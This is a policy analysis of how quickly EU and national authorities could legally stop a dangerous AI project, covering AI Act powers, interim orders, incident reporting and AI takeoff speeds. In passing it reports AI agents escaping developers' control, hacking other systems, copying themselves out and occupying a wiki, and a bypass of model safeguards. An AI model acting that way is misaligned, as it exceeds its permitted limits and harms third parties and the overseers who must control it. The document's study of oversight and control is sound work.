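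Competition law could not justify halting an AI project because it is dangerous, since the law requires harm to competition. Italy's case against Meta could still help estimate how long a halt would take, because an AI company would also demand to see the evidence and answer it. Italy gave Meta that chance and finished in four weeks, which may be close to the minimum for a contested order of this kind. To stop a project within days, an authority would have to issue the order first and hear the company afterwards.

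The Commission has considered speeding up its own procedure. In a consultation described by the International Center for Law & Economics, it asked whether to change the rules so it could impose interim measures even in extremely urgent cases. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), it planned to propose a revised law in the third quarter of 2026 but did not expect member states to agree on it before 2027. Judging by the Italian case, shorter deadlines would help more than a lower threshold.

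### Why national authorities usually moved first

In some of these cases, national authorities had broader powers. France could seize masks, while the Commission could only regulate exports. In others, national and EU powers were similar, but the national authority needed fewer people to agree or gave them less time to decide. The Garante could issue an urgent order by itself, whereas the European Data Protection Board had to wait for a national authority to request one.

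The EU acted within hours of the national authorities only in aviation. EASA already had the power to ground an aircraft, the technical staff to judge the risk and a single remedy that everyone understood. The EU had similar advantages in the Banco Popular resolution. The Commission also already had its power over WhatsApp, but using it required months of procedure, so having a power in advance is not enough to make an authority fast.

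The two levels also influenced each other. Italy's ChatGPT order prompted the Board to set up its task force, and the national export bans pushed the Commission into regulating exports of protective equipment. EASA issued its directive after an afternoon of national groundings, which must have made it harder for the agency to wait. The EU might have taken longer in all these cases if no member state had acted first. Conversely, governments that expect an EU order may see less need to issue their own.

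### Selection bias in the record

All these comparisons are between the EU and whichever member state acted fastest, which gives the national side a large advantage. Suppose each of 27 national authorities has a 10% chance of acting within a week, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. Judging national authorities by the fastest one would therefore make them seem to act within a week in nearly every emergency, even though each one usually would not.

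In practice, authorities copy each other, which makes the effect smaller, but it is still visible in the cases. Italy was the only member state to block ChatGPT in 2023. Several member states had not grounded the 737 MAX when EASA did it for them. A country that acts quickly against a product or online service can at least protect its own residents and set an example. But only the country where a data centre is located can send in the police to stop an AI project there, and that country may not act quickly.

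That government may also want to protect the company. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company that many Germans regarded as a rare national success in technology. In February, Germany's financial regulator responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The company collapsed in June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Boeing, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all foreign to the governments that acted against them, so the speed of those governments is weak evidence of how soon France, for example, would stop a leading French AI developer.

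The EU has also sometimes acted faster than most of its members. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 1 March the Council banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik throughout the EU, and the ban took effect the next day. Poland and the Baltic states had already blocked Russian channels, but most member states had not. The decision required unanimity, so even an EU procedure that seems slow can produce an order in less than a week when governments agree.

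A list of orders leaves out the emergencies in which nobody gave one. After the first 737 MAX crash, neither national authorities nor the EU grounded the aircraft, and without the second crash there would be no dates to compare. The measured delays therefore cover only cases in which officials decided to act. The average delay across all dangerous situations must be longer, and in some of them no order ever came.

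### The harm from acting separately

Fast national action did the most harm when countries were competing for the same thing. Italian hospitals could not buy the masks that France and Germany kept in March 2020, so a quick order in one country made the emergency worse in another. The groundings of the 737 MAX caused much less trouble because every authority wanted the aircraft to stop flying, and each new order made the others more effective. Airlines had to spend a few hours working out which countries they could still fly over, but this disruption was minor compared with the benefit of keeping passengers off the aircraft.

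A halt to an AI project would resemble the groundings if every government wanted the project to stop, but would be more like the mask shortage if some hoped to attract the company, its engineers or its computers. In that case, a developer ordered to stop in one member state could move its work to another, and an early national order might mainly serve as a warning to move. To reduce that risk, the first government could tell a few neighbours in advance and ask them to freeze the company's local servers at the same time. This would cause some delay and some risk of leaks, but probably less of both than waiting for an order from Brussels.

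## The Commission's powers over AI models and their first use in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had a standing power over general-purpose AI models. It could use this power to keep a dangerous model off the EU market within a day or two, before hearing the company's side. In the first four months, it used its new powers to ask AI developers questions and announced no order to stop anything.

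### From an incident report to a recall

Several articles of the AI Act set out the steps that lead to a stop order. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the main powers as escalating from requests for documents to evaluations and then to measures against a model. In an emergency, how fast the Commission could act would depend largely on which steps it could skip.

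The company normally acts first, by reporting a serious incident to the AI Office. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires this "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists what counts as serious: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company could argue that a model that broke into someone else's computers but did little damage had caused none of these.

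The exact deadlines come from the EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists them as a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems. In the invented case of the self-copying model, the company reported eleven days after its engineers' discovery, so a five-day limit would have brought the report forward by six days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral have signed the code, but Meta has not.

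Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. The Commission sets the deadline, so in an urgent case it could ask for an answer the next day.

The Commission can also test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, in which the member states sit. The Office may evaluate a model if a company's answers to an information request were insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. In the second case, it does not have to request information first. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to such a risk.

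The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), make this access very broad. Officials can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that host it and every level of access the company's own employees have. They can require the company to turn off logs that would reveal what the officials are examining. The Commission sets the deadline for giving access, but no rule limits how long the evaluation may take.

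Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures from a model's provider. It can request steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model has no such condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article therefore lets the Commission request a withdrawal or recall without evaluating the model first. The company would probably argue in court that withdrawing a model the Commission had not evaluated was disproportionate, so officials would want good evidence from elsewhere, such as the company's own security logs.

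Before any of these three steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Act does not require one, but Cornelißen expects it to precede most measures. If the company offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The company's right to be heard could cause a longer delay. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows, the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A stop order within days would need this exception.

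A company that ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. A draft in March had proposed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

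These 21 days would not delay a stop order, because the fine is for disobeying the order. But they do weaken the threat of a fine, because a developer three weeks from finishing a valuable training run could finish it and argue about the fine afterwards.

| Step | Deadline | Can the Commission skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report (Article 55) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, if it learns of the danger elsewhere |
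| Information request (91) | The Commission decides | Yes |
| Evaluation (92) | The Commission decides when it gets access; no limit on the evaluation | Yes for a restriction, withdrawal or recall; no for risk-reduction measures |
| Structured dialogue | None | Yes |
| Hearing before a measure (94) | At least 10 working days | Yes, if the matter is urgent enough |
| Reply before a fine (101) | At least 21 days | No, but a stop order does not need a fine |

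### Interim orders

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission provided for them in its procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after its powers began.

Under Article 5(3) of those rules, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full investigation.

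The rules set no minimum time for these steps. Unlike the competition procedure in the WhatsApp case, they do not require a statement of objections or a hearing before an interim measure. The Commission could therefore probably issue such a measure in a day if it already had the evidence. The rules also set no expiry date for the measure, whereas the emergency export controls of 2021 lapsed after six weeks.

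Because the Commission must find an infringement, it would have no basis for an interim order against a very dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. In practice, it could usually allege an infringement, because the Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect their models against theft and tampering. A developer that had lost control of a model would find it hard to prove that it had done both.

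A company could also challenge the interim power itself. The AI Act authorised the Commission to set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines through implementing acts. Such acts may fill in the details of a law but may not add to its essential content, and a power to stop a product before any formal case seems to be more than a detail. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, puts interim measures in the law itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that its rules only explain how to do so urgently. That reply seems reasonable for a model already on the market, because Article 93 and the urgency exception together lead to much the same result.

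The penalty for disobeying an interim order is less clear. Article 101 lists refusal to carry out an Article 93 measure among the grounds for a fine, but does not list breach of an interim order. A careful official might therefore issue an urgent Article 93 request at the same time, so that a refusal would be punishable even if a court ruled that breaching the interim order was not itself grounds for a fine.

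### Inspections and daily penalties under the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office further powers over AI *systems*, the products that companies build on their models. When the same company has developed both the model and the system, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against the system. Exceptions apply to critical infrastructure, banks, police and some other uses.

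For these systems the AI Office has several powers that the articles on models lack:

- Its officials can enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.
- They can seal premises for as long as an inspection requires.
- If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.
- The AI Office can impose a penalty for each day a company refuses to comply, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.
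- It can use the remedies in the general law on product checks, which include making a product "inoperable".

Making a system inoperable comes closer to switching it off than anything in the articles on models. The daily penalty also suits an emergency better than a single fine, because the company pays more for each day it delays. But officials may enter only the premises of the company concerned, and many AI developers rent their computers from cloud providers. Officials may seal a building only to protect the inspection, so they could not keep a data centre sealed afterwards.

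The AI Office would normally have to find that the system broke a rule before ordering corrective measures. The amendments postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so fewer rules apply until then.

The amendments reduce national authorities' power under the AI Act. An authority that suspects that one of these systems does not comply with the Act must ask the AI Office to deal with it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. National authorities can still act under other laws, as Italy's data protection authority did against ChatGPT in 2023. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market, but it does not need the authority's consent.

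### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

All these powers depend on the AI Act applying to the project. That is doubtful if the developer is still testing the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in the incidents of summer 2026.

The argument that the Commission cannot act against an unreleased model starts with Article 3(63), which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of "general-purpose AI model". The duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of general-purpose models. If an unreleased model is not one, its developer has no duty to report an incident, and the Commission has no infringement on which to base an interim order. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy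 professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The remedies of withdrawal and recall also fit this reading, since they can apply only to a model that has been supplied.

The Commission's position, that duties run from the start of the large pre-training run, also has support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Act's introduction, in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run can also arise well before release, which would be odd if legislators wanted the Commission to ignore the model until it went on sale.

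Opponents can answer each point. A recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot override it. The reference to risks from development could mean flaws that arise in training and remain in the finished product. A duty to notify the Commission does not imply that the Commission may stop the project.

The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception might help the Commission, since an agent that reaches another company's computers is certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

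The Commission may not need to win this argument in full. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would be supervising a company that sells advanced models in the EU, and the company's testing of new models would be evidence of how well it controls risk. Some of the tests may also have involved released models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the OpenAI models included Sol, which she called the company's flagship. If OpenAI had already put the version it tested on the market, the exemption for work before release would not protect it.

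The Commission therefore has a fairly good case against a company that already sells models in Europe, but a poor one against a laboratory that has never released a model. Either could ask the EU courts to annul an order, and no court has yet interpreted the exemption in a case like this.

Even if the Act applies to testing, withdrawing a model from sale would not end the tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers could also say they had shut down the model and were using a different one. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' access to the internet until the company had fixed its safety problems. The Commission might be able to request this under Article 93 as a measure to reduce risk, though it would have to evaluate the model first. Such an order would do more than a recall to address an escape during testing, and a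 company might accept it more readily because it could continue its research.

### The first four months

The EU responded to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 as follows:

- 31 July: Commission officials say that both companies told them about the incidents before the public learned of them. They will see whether to "follow up more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).
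- 2 August: The Commission's enforcement powers begin.
- Late August: The AI Office sends its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers, mostly ones with which it has had no informal contact.
- 11 September: A Commission spokesman says that it could recall models in extreme cases.
- 16 September: Commission president Ursula von der Leyen calls for "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI.
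- 14 October: Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies. By then it has sent each of them an information request.
- 4 December: Bloomberg reports that formal cases could open that month or in January. A spokesperson says that the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is still assessing the replies.

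The Commission had not opened a formal case by 6 December, 129 days after Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. It took 50 days to open its WhatsApp case after Meta changed its terms, and the US government took two days in June to get two Claude models taken offline. The Commission has not issued an order, so this episode does not show how long one would take.

Some of the delay was the Commission's choice. According to Constantin, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests only after it judged those documents insufficient. It could have sent the requests on 2 August. Stanciuc reports that in October the office asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Officials would need to know that on the first day of an emergency.

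Von der Leyen's call for pacing did not change the legal position. She made it in her annual State of the Union speech, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, as did Elon Musk. Von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss it, according to Soares. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries. If the companies agreed to slow down, the Commission could perhaps learn where their models were and how to stop them before it had to give any orders. But the agreement would be voluntary, so a company could leave it when a halt mattered most.

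### Dialogue and missing reports

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. The dialogues began in 2025, a year before the Commission could use its enforcement powers.

One advantage of dialogue is that engineers may explain a problem more frankly to officials they know than to investigators preparing a fine. Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public, so informal contact got information to Brussels early in that case. In an emergency, a developer that trusted the officials might also switch off a model at their request while lawyers were still writing the order.

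But the Commission then learns mainly what companies choose to tell it, and their formal reports have been unreliable. OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident is one example. In another case that spring, OpenAI agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for about two months. The company confirmed this publicly on 5 September, weeks after its leadership found out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the case promptly or only when it was about to become public.

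Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine a company for failing to report, which may explain some of the poor reporting. Fining the next company that reports late would give other developers a good reason to meet the deadlines. The Commission could do this without deciding what counts as a dangerous model, though it might have to decide whether the Act covers incidents in testing.

### A 36-person evaluation unit

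The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, Stan reported. That is about one person for each company that received an information request in August, although other parts of the AI Office also work on these cases. In a study cited by Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has since made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems as well. It requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget negotiations.

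Thirty-six people could write one urgent order, but they are probably too few to follow every leading developer closely. Without knowing the developers well, they would have to start almost from nothing when a crisis began. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the law already gives the AI Office the powers it needs, but that the Commission must provide the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately.

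The procedural rules let the Commission bring in outside experts without a new selection process each time. It can keep a list of approved evaluators and appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the company, or with any other provider, in at least the past 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but many of the people who know how to test advanced models have recently worked for the developers. The Commission would benefit from making these checks before it needs the experts.

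Officials may already be able to examine some models without a new request. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. This access saves time only for those models, and a dangerous project might involve a newer one.

### Why a slow investigation is weak evidence about an emergency

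A slow investigation does not prove that the Commission would be slow in an emergency. The companies disclosed the July incidents afterwards, and no public report suggests that the agents were still attacking anyone while the Commission studied the documents, so waiting another month did little harm. To fine a company, the Commission also needs evidence and reasoning that will survive an appeal, and it could lose the case if it prepared them too hastily.

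The Commission endorsed the sale of Banco Popular within hours and controlled vaccine exports in eight days, while its full competition investigations take years. The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. As Christoph recounts, the Commission opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, within months of the duties taking effect, and issued the first fine two years later, in December 2025. Those two years are a poor guide to how soon it could block a model that was attacking hospitals.

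Autumn 2026 provides some evidence of how fast the Commission could act in an emergency, because some of the causes of delay would remain. The dispute over testing would be just as unsettled on the first day of a crisis, and the Commission's lawyers would have to decide whether to risk an order anyway. The evaluation unit would have the same staff. Companies might also report late again, especially if they hoped to fix the problem before anyone heard about it.

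Late reporting is the most worrying of these. The RubyGems incident happened in May, and outside researchers published an account of it on 11 September. If those agents had kept spreading and officials had relied on OpenAI to report them, the Commission could have lost more than three months before starting to draft an order.

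## How response times compare with the speed of an AI takeoff

How much a delay of 16 or 187 days matters depends on how fast the AI improves in the meantime. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time AI would need to get from human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, gives his three categories:

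- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

In a slow takeoff, governments could set up new institutions and correct their mistakes, but in a fast one they could use only what they had already prepared.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Bostrom described how fast an AI system gets smarter as the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. While people do the research, the effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy computers. If AI does the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless the difficulty rises faster than the effort.

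Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this balance as a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and software twice as capable does twice as much research per day, each doubling in capability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

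For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought first guessed 1 to 4 for AI software in general, but lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while the AI in its model would not. That range spans 1, the threshold for an explosion, so the evidence does not settle whether one would happen. Forethought considers it "at least decently likely". Even without an explosion, there could be another year or so of progress at about the 2025 rate, starting from AI that can already do research.

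Diminishing returns could slow an AI takeoff, and so could limited computing power. Researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many at once. Training the most powerful models also occupies large data centres for months. Forethought expects these limits to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because with better algorithms, both experiments and training runs would need less computing power. For example, a developer whose methods became 30 times as efficient could train a larger model in a third of the time.

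The explosion could also involve hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Governments would have more time to notice the hardware loops because these need new equipment and factories, whereas a software explosion could happen inside existing data centres.

### Forecasts in late 2026

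Forethought's paper suggested that the first AI able to automate its own development might lead to much better AI within months. It estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in 2025 and might double "every few days or faster" soon after full automation.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

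In November 2026, the same group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

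Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

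- February 2027 is the median when they keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure.
- July or September 2027 comes from extending the recent trend in research skill, without any further speed-up from automation.
- Mid-2028 comes from extending what AI company staff report about their own productivity, which may be too optimistic.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Since the model was so wrong about the present, it may also be wrong about 2027, in either direction.

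Other close observers of the field differ on the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. In Bostrom's terms, nearly all these forecasts describe a moderate takeoff.

### The case for gradual change

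The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contrasts this view with *AI 2027*. In September 2026, Narayanan applied it to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research work AI could do. He argued that AI could do every task people know how to specify and still not cause an intelligence explosion, because people would be needed for the work between those tasks, which is harder to define. He cited software companies as a precedent. Many now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster.

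METR's estimate, published six weeks later, is some evidence against his view, since it suggests that automating research tasks has already made progress much faster at one company. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a doubled pace is still far from an explosion, and a bottleneck might appear only when AI does nearly all the work.

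In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the data behind the forecasts. He compared projections of the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the projections in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times both. A gap is unsurprising because real research work is messier than a benchmark. His stronger point is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That makes a takeoff in 2027 less likely, although AI limited to short tasks may still speed up research if a company runs enough of it.

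### How long the authorities took

The table collects the times to order from the cases in earlier sections, from shortest to longest.

| Measure | Days to order | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Spain: sale of Banco Popular, 2017 | Under 1 | Finding that the bank was failing |
| Spain: air traffic controllers, 2010 | Under 1 | Walkout |
| Britain and the EU aviation agency: 737 MAX, 2019 | 2 | Second crash |
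| France: TikTok, 2024 | 2 | Start of the riots |
| Italy: DeepSeek, 2025 | 2 | Regulator's first questions |
| United States: Claude models, 2026 | 2 | Publication of the bypass |
| Italy: Covid decree-law, 2020 | 3 | First locally transmitted case |
| Council: Russian broadcasters, 2022 | 5 | Invasion of Ukraine |
| Commission: vaccine exports, 2021 | 8 | AstraZeneca's announcement |
| Italy: ChatGPT, 2023 | 10 | Data leak |
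| France: masks, 2020 | 12 | Italy's first local case |
| Netherlands: Nexperia, 2025 | 12 | First reports to the ministry |
| Commission: protective equipment, 2020 | 23 | Italy's first local case |
| Italy: WhatsApp, 2025 | 70 (29 from formal opening) | Meta's new terms |
| Council: gas demand, 2022 | 162 (16 from proposal) | Invasion of Ukraine |
| Commission: WhatsApp, 2026 | 237 (187 from formal opening) | Meta's new terms |
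| Commission: OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, 2026 | No order after 129 | Anthropic's disclosure |

Ordinary laws took an average of 17 months from proposal to adoption, and the fastest emergency law took 17 days.

### What a delay costs

If an AI's capability doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D days. The next table applies this to five of the delays above, for doubling times of three months, one month and one week.

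| Delay | Doubles every 91 days | Every 30.4 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (several national orders) | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 8 days (vaccine exports) | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 16 days (gas, from proposal) | 1.13 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 70 days (WhatsApp, Italy) | 1.7 | 4.9 | 1,024 |
| 187 days (WhatsApp, Commission, from opening) | 4.2 | 71 | Over 100 million |

If an AI's capability doubled every three months, it would be 13% more capable after 16 days and about four times as capable after 187. If it doubled every month, a 16-day response would still be tolerable, but after 187 days officials would face a system quite unlike the one they had started to investigate. Doubling every week would make the AI about 100 million times as capable after 187 days, which is unrealistic because progress would almost certainly reach some limit first.

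The results depend heavily on the starting point. The gas regulation took 162 days if timed from the invasion. In that time, a capability that doubled every three months would grow 3.4-fold, and one that doubled monthly would grow about 40-fold.

The three-month figure comes from a measurement of one research skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems and let them choose the experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. They compared each model with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that human baseline. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

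The doubling time could plausibly be from 1.7 to 5 months, so a 187-day delay could multiply this skill by 2.3 to 12. In the same experiments, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. By that measure, 187 days would bring a gain of about a third.

Neither trend measures overall capability. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can pick a problem worth solving, and their tasks had quick, clear scores that real research often lacks. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a newly invented component, though the human experts' submissions had none either.

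Danger also may not grow in proportion to capability. A model that is 13% better at research may be no more dangerous, or it may be just capable enough to break out of its test environment. A short delay is less likely to be disastrous than a long one, but nobody can say in advance that 16 days would be safe.

### Why the last weeks could be the fastest

The table assumes a constant doubling time, but in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would shrink. In Forethought's model with r at 2, the top of its adjusted range, if the first doubling takes 91 days, the next four take about 64, 46, 32 and 23 days. Those five doublings take 256 days in total, and the sixth takes 16.

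If ministers began a 16-day procedure on the first day, the AI would improve by little more than a tenth before they finished. If they began it on day 256, the AI would double in capability before they finished. In the model, the doublings become infinitely fast by day 311. That cannot happen in reality, but a takeoff lasting most of a year could still leave very little time near the end. If r were 0.5, each doubling would take longer than the last, and waiting would become less risky.

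### Which procedures would be fast enough

In a slow takeoff, which would last several decades, even an ordinary law would be fast enough. The AI Act took more than five years from proposal to the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over models. Governments would still need emergency orders for accidents, but they could spend years improving the rules for issuing them.

Moderate takeoffs vary widely in length, so whether the EU could act in time depends on how long the takeoff lasted. In a three-year takeoff, Parliament and the Council could probably pass an ordinary law before the end if they began early. In a one-year takeoff, a law that took the average time to pass would come too late. An interim order that took as long as the Commission's WhatsApp order would use up about two-thirds of the year. The Council could act in time if the Commission made a proposal promptly, but if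 ministers took as long as they did over gas in 2022, nearly half the year would be gone.

If the takeoff lasted three months, the Commission's WhatsApp procedure would outlast it, and Italy's would take more than two of those months. The faster options are standing powers, ministerial orders and decree-laws, all of which authorities have used within two weeks. The Council might also act in time, since it banned the Russian broadcasters within five days of the invasion. But everyone could see the invasion, and ministers might need much longer to agree that a takeoff was happening.

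Almost none of these procedures would be fast enough for a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasted four or five days, an order that took two days to issue might still arrive in time if the developer obeyed at once. If it lasted an afternoon, even a process as fast as the overnight sale of Banco Popular would be too slow. Only measures already in place could help, such as a rule that developers must build in an automatic shutdown. Stock exchanges use a similar mechanism, which automatically suspends trading when prices fall too far.

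### Starting the clock at the first warning

These comparisons may be too pessimistic, because a government does not have to wait for the emergency. If it responded to early signs that AI was speeding up its own development, it could have months to act. METR's study, published on 5 November 2026, is an example of such a sign. Counting from that day to the dates in the November update gives:

| Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher | Time from METR's study | Procedures that could finish by then |
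|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | About 3 to 4 months | Standing powers, decrees, a prompt Council measure, an interim order as fast as Italy's |
| July to September 2027 | About 8 to 11 months | Also an interim order as slow as the Commission's |
| Mid-2028 | About 20 months | Also an average ordinary law |

On this view, the EU would have been fast enough in most past cases if it had started soon enough. But it might not start soon enough, because governments have often waited until harm was visible. After the first 737 MAX crash, regulators let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months. Electricity prices had been very high for about a year before the Commission proposed its emergency measures.

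There are exceptions. The US government acted against the Claude models when it knew of a way around their safeguards but had announced no resulting damage, and the Dutch minister intervened at Nexperia to prevent a loss he expected. In both cases, though, officials could point to a specific problem at a specific company. A minister who had only an estimate that research is going twice as fast could not point to a breach of the rules or a victim. An order based on that estimate would also look like an expensive mistake if Narayanan turned out to be right.

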